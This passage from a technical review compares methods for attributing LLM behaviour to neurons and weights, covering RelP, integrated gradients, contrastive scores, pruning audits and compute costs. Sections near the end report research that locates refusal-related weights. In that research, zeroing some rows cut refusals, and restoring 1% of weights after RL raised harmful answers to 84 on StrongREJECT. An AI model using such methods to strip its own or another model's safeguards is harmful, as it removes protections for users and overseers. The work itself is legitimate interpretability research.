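- In SiLU, it holds the logistic factor fixed.
- In RMSNorm, it holds the divisor fixed.
- In an attention head, it holds the attention weights fixed.
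- In a gated MLP, it halves the gradient through each of the two factors, so that they don't both get full credit for the product.

RelP's rule for SiLU can even change the sign of a score. Raising $x$ from -2 to 0 raises the function's output from -0.24 to 0. The ordinary gradient at -2 is about -0.09, which predicts a change of -0.18, in the wrong direction. With the logistic factor fixed at 0.12, RelP predicts +0.24, which is exact. Halving prevents the product in a gated MLP from being counted twice. If the two factors are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its ordinary gradient gives 6 for both, or 12 in total, although their product is 6. Halving gives each factor 3. But because RelP fixes the attention weights, it can't credit a component for changing where a head attends.

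Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on their subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference that remains when only the selected neurons stay active, which should be close to 1. They also measured completeness, the share that remains when only the selected neurons are replaced, which should be close to 0.

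With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. The researchers count the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. RelP also did better than ten-step integrated gradients in almost every setting, including a version without altered sentences, which multiplies each activation by its gradient.

RelP scores are still estimates, but researchers can test them directly. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, call RelP a "hypothesis generator". They ranked neurons with RelP, then ran two tests on the top ones. They replaced the neurons' activations with averages to test whether the model depends on them, and with activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number to test whether they can change the verb. In Pythia-1B, they narrowed the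 main pathway for agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. Both tests would work just as well on components ranked by a contrastive score.

### How accurate are the gradient estimates?

The accuracy of the first-order approximation behind attribution patching varies between models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared it with exact patching of each attention head in Llama-3.1-70B. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a 95% overlap in their top 20 heads, but their rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Attribution patching therefore identified the most influential heads well but ranked the many heads with small effects less reliably. This is a minor problem when choosing the top heads to steer, but a larger one when choosing the bottom heads to delete.

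Attribution patching failed to approximate activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots using images and written instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.09 between the two, which was not statistically significant. For changes to direction words in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but activation patching showed a negative effect. Gradient scores, like contrastive ones, therefore need to be checked in each new model.

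Gradient methods also need a number at the output to differentiate. Subject-verb agreement provides one, but style and sycophancy are spread over a long response, so they have no obvious one. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start from contrasting long responses, such as one in verse and one in prose. They measure how much of the prompt's effect on the response passes through components such as attention heads, and steer with the components that have the strongest effect. In tests on refusal, sycophancy and style in three models, this worked better than choosing heads with probes when they steered only a few heads. The result favors measuring effects over training probes, but it doesn't show how a contrastive score would have done, because probes and contrastive scores can choose different heads.

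### A causal audit of component rankings

Eswar and colleagues tested seven rankings of weight rows by zeroing the rows and measuring how much this harmed the model. A good ranking should put essential rows at the top and expendable ones at the bottom. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. LRP here is a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention, and the combined ranking averages each row's rank under LRP and integrated gradients. Stability is the rank correlation between scores from 8 texts and scores from 128.

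| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda, summed over rows | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |

Mean activation gives an almost perfectly stable ranking, but deleting the rows it ranks lowest leaves Llama 3 with a perplexity of 140,000. This is worse than assigning equal probability to every token in the model's vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

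A perplexity of 98 is also poor. After the removal guided by integrated gradients, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 38%, compared with 67% for the intact model and about 30% for the destroyed ones. Removing 30% of the rows at once, without retraining, damages the model whichever method is used to choose them.

The smaller models are more informative at low removal rates, where some of the pruned versions have not collapsed. LLaMA-3.2-3B has a perplexity of 13 when intact. Removing the lowest-scoring 5% of rows raised it to 17 with integrated gradients, 495 with mean activation and 419 with random selection. Mean activation was no better than chance at finding dispensable rows, so a small output doesn't make a row dispensable. Rows with large outputs do tend to be essential, since removing the highest-scoring 5% raised perplexity to 164,000 with mean activation and 290,000 with integrated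 gradients, compared with 882 for random rows.

Much of the advantage of the gradient methods comes from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues counted the rows that each method removed from every layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, then removed the same number of random rows from each layer instead. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301, which is about 70% of the way from fully random selection to integrated gradients on a logarithmic scale. With the layer counts from LRP, random rows gave 459, which is better than the 830 from LRP's own rows, so there is no sign here that LRP picked better rows within each layer than chance would. Eswar and colleagues emphasize that neither control matches the combined ranking's 66.

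This may also help explain why mean activation did so badly. The audit ranks rows from all layers and matrices together, and typical outputs can be much larger in one layer than in another, so ranking by raw size could remove almost all the rows from some layers. Ranking rows within each layer might partly fix this, and the same precaution makes sense for raw differences in means.

However, the audit doesn't directly test contrastive scores. Mean activation is a row's average absolute output over ordinary text, with no positive or negative examples. A row that outputs 5 on both positive and negative examples ranks high by mean activation but has a separation score of zero. Wanda, as used here, also involves no contrast.

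### Finding rows that change refusals

In a second test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that make a model comply with harmful requests. They measured how strongly the model prefers tokens that begin a refusal ("Unfortunately") over tokens that begin a compliant answer ("Sure"), and used gradient attribution to estimate each row's contribution to this preference. They selected rows that push toward compliance more on harmful prompts than on matching harmless ones, penalizing rows that matter for ordinary text. This selection contrasts estimated effects on the output rather than activations. Zeroing the selected rows should make the model refuse harmful requests.

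In LLaMA-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal rate to 82–95% on prompts about hate and crime, while the model refused at most 8% of the matching harmless prompts. For each category, the researchers compared the rows chosen with LRP against three random sets with the same number of rows in every layer.

| Harm category | Rows zeroed | Refusals, chosen rows | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
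| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within a layer clearly mattered here, unlike in the test of LRP on ordinary text, but the edits were not very selective. After the edits for hate and crime, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for medical and legal prompts removed so many rows that accuracy on GSM8K fell to about zero.

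Zeroing rows with high mean activation had the opposite effect and cut refusals of hateful prompts from 49% to 12%. The researchers again used unsigned magnitudes rather than the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so this isn't evidence against a contrastive score. But zeroing rows with high contrastive scores could also reduce refusals, because a row that is more active on harmful prompts might help the model refuse them.

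LRP and integrated gradients both succeeded, though they selected largely different rows. Of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both. This makes it hard to argue that agreement between methods identifies the right components. If many sets of rows can produce the same behavior, a contrastive ranking could work even if it differs almost completely from a gradient ranking.

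### Learning which components to keep

Instead of estimating effects from gradients at a few points, one can train a mask directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component a learned score. At each training step they draw a random number $k$ and turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. Each component then takes a mixture of two activations:

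$$\alpha_i\,v_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,v_i'.$$

A mask value $\alpha_i$ of 1 keeps the activation computed in the current run, and a value of 0 replaces it with the activation from the altered input. If the model's answer gets worse, gradient descent adjusts the scores. Because $k$ changes at every step, training produces one ranking that works for small and large selections, so the researchers don't need to train a separate mask for each size.

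The method is closely related to gradient attribution. The gradient at the first training step is a version of activation difference times gradient, minus a constant. One step of ordinary gradient descent, averaged over the random choices of $k$, gives a version of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores adapt to the effects of changing many components together, which a single attribution pass doesn't capture.

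Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top components, replaces the others with activations from altered inputs, and averages the model's remaining preference for the correct answer over selections of different sizes. The intact model's preference counts as 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected components often produced a much stronger preference than the whole model does, which can happen when the replacement disables components that push against the correct answer. The score depends mostly on large selections. On a second measure that gives more weight to small selections, the method was sometimes slightly worse than integrated gradients, so its lead matters less to someone who wants a short list of neurons.

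The researchers also trained the mask to find the weights that make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for harmful answers, and restored the top 1% of weights to their values before instruction tuning. The table compares the mask with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path. The researchers trained and scored both methods with the same objective and restored the same share of weights for each.

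| Weights restored | Harmful answers (StrongREJECT) | Math (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| 1%, expected gradients | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| 1%, Matryoshka attribution | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 |

The learned mask removed more refusals than the gradient method and did much less damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. But it requires training and a reward that defines the behavior, so it is an alternative to training-free scoring rather than an improved version of it.

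### Activation difference against gradient attribution

The most useful comparison would rank the same MLP neurons by difference in means and by gradient attribution, then intervene on the neurons each method selects. None of the experiments above does this. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested eight other methods on their benchmark, but none of them used activation differences. Antverg and Belinkov compared their difference in means only with probes. The 17-model study of language neurons mentioned earlier shows that multiplying by the gradient changes the ranking, but the new ranking isn't necessarily better.

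The closest work is on sparse autoencoder features. Eswar and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that compared activation difference, attribution patching and similarity to a known direction as ways to select features that cause refusals. The best method for selecting these features may not be the best for selecting neurons or weight rows.

The experiment would be easy to add to an existing study, because attribution patching already computes the activation difference before multiplying it by the gradient. On the agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, one could rank the neurons by $|\Delta_i|\,\lVert w_i \rVert$, by attribution patching and by RelP, and measure faithfulness and completeness for the top 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000. Some neurons would probably rank high by activation difference because they detect that the noun is "keys" rather than "key", even if the model doesn't use them to choose the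 verb. If the activation difference needed 1,000 neurons to match the top 200 from RelP, using the gradient would make the list five times shorter. If it needed only 250, a researcher who can run only forward passes would lose little by using it.

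## What do the scores cost on a large model?

The compute needed for a contrastive score depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and 458,752 MLP neurons in 32 layers, and a contrast set might contain 200 prompts of 50 tokens each.

### Computation

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition. The 10,000 tokens in the contrast set therefore take

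$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^4 = 1.6 \times 10^{14}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, well below the peak of current data-center models, needs 1.6 seconds. Adding up the activations takes only about a ten-thousandth as many operations.

| Method | Passes over the 200 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive score | 1 forward | 1.6 seconds |
| Gradient attribution | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3.2 seconds |
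| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 16 forward, 16 backward | 51 seconds |
| Ablating every neuron separately | 458,752 forward | 8.5 days |

The backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass if it calculates gradients only for activations. Calculating them for the weights too, as training does, would double the compute for the backward pass.

Measured times fit these ratios. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed methods that score the words of a film review rather than the model's components but use the same kinds of passes. On Llama 3.1 8B, reading the attention weights took 0.31 seconds per review, multiplying the input by its gradient took 0.63 seconds, and integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds.

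A full pipeline takes longer than one would estimate from the arithmetic. *RACE* reports 587 seconds for 378 programming prompts on Qwen3-4B with one consumer GPU, or about 1.6 seconds per prompt. This includes both the forward passes and the later scoring stages.

Integrated gradients takes 51 seconds when all neurons move together from one activation to the other. Zhang and Wang point out that this mixes the neurons' effects, and that moving one component at a time takes far more compute. They put the time for attention heads at about 25 GPU-days per task in an 8-billion-parameter model. Moving 458,752 neurons one at a time would take 272 days with the prompts above, so ablating each neuron and measuring the effect directly would be much quicker.

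Ablation can also be sped up, because ablating a neuron doesn't change the outputs of earlier layers. Saving those outputs and restarting from the neuron's own layer roughly halves the 8.5 days.

*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) goes much further by averaging all examples of a concept into one vector and ablating each neuron only on that vector. In the Llama example, this would replace 10,000 tokens per neuron with one and cut the time to just over a minute. But the shortcut changes what the experiment measures. The vector is an average of final-layer outputs, but the method feeds it into the first layer, which never normally receives such a vector. The method also goes straight from the ablated neuron's layer to the output, so it misses any effect the neuron has through later layers.

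### Memory and streaming

Means and *t* statistics need very little memory because one can compute them in a stream. For each neuron and each side of the contrast, it is enough to keep the sum $S$ of the activations and the sum $Q$ of their squares. After $n$ examples,

$$\mu = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{Q - S^2/n}{n-1}.$$

That makes four numbers per neuron, or 7.3 MB for the whole model at four bytes each. The program can discard the activations after every prompt, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of prompts. *RACE* keeps one number for each of Qwen3-4B's 497,664 neurons, which takes 0.95 MB, and its peak GPU memory was the same as for running the model alone.

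The formula for $s^2$ can fail on outlier dimensions. Suppose a dimension is always near 13,000 and varies by about 0.1. Its square is about 169 million, and 32-bit numbers of that size are 16 apart, so rounding swamps a variance of 0.01. Welford's algorithm avoids the problem by updating the mean $\mu$ and the sum of squared deviations $M$ with each new value $x$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{x-\mu}{n}, \qquad M_{\text{new}} = M + (x-\mu)(x-\mu_{\text{new}}).$$

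Firing frequencies, which *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) uses for LAPE, are even simpler to compute, since each needs only a count. Thresholding each neuron at its own median is harder, because the median isn't known until all the examples have passed through the model.

Computing exact ROC area and average precision requires stored values, because each new positive example has to be compared with every earlier negative one. A mean and a variance aren't enough for that comparison.

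Storing only each neuron's last-token activation for each prompt still takes little space, 184 MB at two bytes per value. With these values stored, one can shuffle the labels a thousand times without running the model again. Storing the activations at every token takes 9.2 GB, and writing that to a disk at 1 GB per second takes longer than computing it.

One way to use less memory is to run all 200 prompts through the first layer, score its neurons, discard their activations and move on to the next layer. This takes no extra computation. At any time, it needs 287 MB for the layer's neurons and 82 MB for the residual stream. For much larger datasets, one can sort activations into fixed bins and keep only the counts. With 100 bins, the counts take 367 MB regardless of the number of tokens, but activations in the same bin are treated as ties.

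### How much does avoiding gradients save?

Some published comparisons make gradients seem to need much more compute than they do. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a Wanda score on Qwen2.5-3B took 12.1 seconds and 7.4 GB, while a gradient score took 584.9 seconds and 13.8 GB.

But that run computed a gradient for each of the model's 3.1 billion weights, and storing those gradients alone took 6.2 GB. Scoring neurons requires gradients only for their activations. In the paper's main experiments, a gradient pass over a small set of added weights needed about 0.73 GB beyond the model. That pass used a 4-bit model and gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass instead of storing them all.

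*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. On a 9-billion-parameter model, evaluating 12,000 English-German examples with forward passes alone took 26 minutes and used 25.7 GB of memory. Computing gradients for the attention weights took 39 minutes and used 58.3 GB, even with the batch size halved from two examples to one. Gradients took 1.5 times as long and used 2.3 times as much memory.

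The extra memory grows with prompt length. A forward pass can discard a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has its input, but an ordinary backward pass uses them again. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two factors of the gated MLP and their product take 2.75 MB per token across all layers, which is 138 MB for a 50-token prompt and 11 GB for a 4,000-token prompt. Checkpointing avoids most of this memory use by recomputing the values, which takes roughly one more forward pass.

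Maka and colleagues computed gradients in 16-bit and 8-bit models, so gradient methods don't always require 32-bit numbers, although *Perturbation Probing* (2026) states that they do. The paper also states that they require about three times as much memory. However, some programs for running compressed models don't implement a backward pass. With those programs, a contrastive score may be the only practical option, provided the program gives access to the activations.

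Forward passes alone can produce a better ranking than gradients, depending on the model. *Perturbation Probing* ranks MLP neurons using two forward passes per prompt and compares its ranking with those from three gradient methods. In Qwen3-4B, intervening on its top ten neurons had a larger effect (-56%) than intervening on the top ten from the best gradient method (-41%), but in Llama the gradient methods did better.

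### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Scoring the same prompts on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 14 seconds at the same speed. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of 28,672 MLP neurons each, or about 2.3 million in total, so the running sums grow to 37 MB and the last-token values to 918 MB. Both are much smaller than the model's weights, which take 140 GB at two bytes each. If the weights are spread over several GPUs, each GPU can keep the sums for its own neurons.

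Ablating every neuron takes about a year on the larger model, compared with 8.5 days on the smaller one, because there are five times as many neurons and each forward pass takes almost nine times as long.

Mixture-of-experts models have a different problem, which is that each neuron processes fewer tokens. These models replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends every token to only a few of them. This keeps computation low, but if an expert handles 1 token in 16, its neurons' averages are based on only 625 of the 10,000 tokens, which makes their standard error four times as large.

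Last-token pooling makes this worse because such an expert handles only about 12 of the 200 final tokens, six on each side of the contrast. With so few examples, chance alone produces very high scores. Giving the expert 10,000 tokens would take 160,000 tokens of text, and experts that the router rarely uses would need even more. Processing 160,000 tokens would take only 26 seconds if the model uses 8 billion parameters per token, so finding enough good examples is likely to be harder.

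The router can also make neurons look selective when they aren't. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 whenever its expert runs, and the expert handles 10% of positive tokens and 2% of negative ones. Counting the neuron as zero on all other tokens gives averages of 0.2 and 0.04, and every neuron in the expert with a constant activation shows the same fivefold ratio. Averaging only over the tokens that the expert handles gives 2 for both positive and negative tokens. This second average is a better measure of the neuron itself, and the difference in routing should have a separate score for the whole expert.

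In mixture-of-experts models, gradients also miss a neuron's effect on which experts the router picks, because a small change in activation usually doesn't alter that choice. Ablation does capture this effect. There is less evidence for these models, since the audit by Eswar and colleagues covered only models without experts.

### Testing a shortlist

Scoring usually takes a small part of the total time when researchers also test their rankings. Eswar and colleagues needed less than 15 GPU-minutes per model to compute scores, but three to nine hours to test them. Zhang and Wang took 1.6 seconds to compute gradient scores for 32,491 connections in GPT-2, then at least 12 minutes to test selections of ten different sizes.

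The practical solution is to score every component and intervene only on a shortlist. Maka and colleagues looked for attention heads that help a translation model when they attend more to the words that determine a pronoun. Testing ten kinds of connection for each of the 9-billion-parameter model's 1,344 heads would have taken 5,824 GPU-hours. Ranking them by gradient and testing the top 3% takes about 175, including less than one for the gradients.

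But a shortlist can miss important components. In the same study, the gradient ranking's average precision ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 across models and datasets. How much attention a head normally paid to the relevant words did not reliably predict whether more attention would help, so a shortlist based on attention alone could have been worse. Zhang and Wang describe a head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A second-order correction moved it up to 12th but took nearly three times as much computation as the original estimate.

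For the Llama example, a reasonable procedure with a contrastive score would be:

1. Score all 458,752 neurons on the 200 prompts and keep the top 500 (1.6 seconds).
2. Run the intact model on 200 new prompts, then ablate all 500 neurons together and measure the change (3.2 seconds).
3. Do the same with 99 random sets of 500 neurons, each with the same number of neurons per layer and similar activation sizes (2.6 minutes). If the selection were no better than the controls, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing the most damage.
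4. Ablate each of the 500 neurons separately, along with 500 matched random neurons (27 minutes).

The whole procedure takes 29 minutes, and scoring accounts for less than 0.1% of it. The running sums from the first step also provide the averages needed for mean ablation and for matching the controls by activation size. In a mixture-of-experts model, the controls should come from the same experts, because ablating a neuron in a rarely used expert leaves most tokens unaffected.

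The group test is meant to catch redundant neurons, like S and T in the earlier example. Testing every pair among the 500 would take 55 hours, but testing every pair among the top 50 takes only 33 minutes. *Perturbation Probing* needs only about 150 forward passes for validation because it tests the selected neurons together, ablating them at five strengths on 16 prompts and then patching and restoring them.

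A backward pass would add only 1.6 seconds to the 29 minutes, so speed is little reason to avoid gradients if the software supports them and the task has a suitable output to differentiate. One could then shortlist the top 250 neurons from each ranking, which would also provide the missing comparison between the two rankings.

Validation takes longer if the model has to write full answers. Generating 250 tokens for each of the 200 prompts adds 50,000 tokens to every test, so each test takes at least 9.6 seconds instead of 1.6, and the whole procedure takes about three hours. Testing the top 10% of neurons one at a time would miss fewer influential ones, but it would take 20 hours without generated answers and about five days with them.
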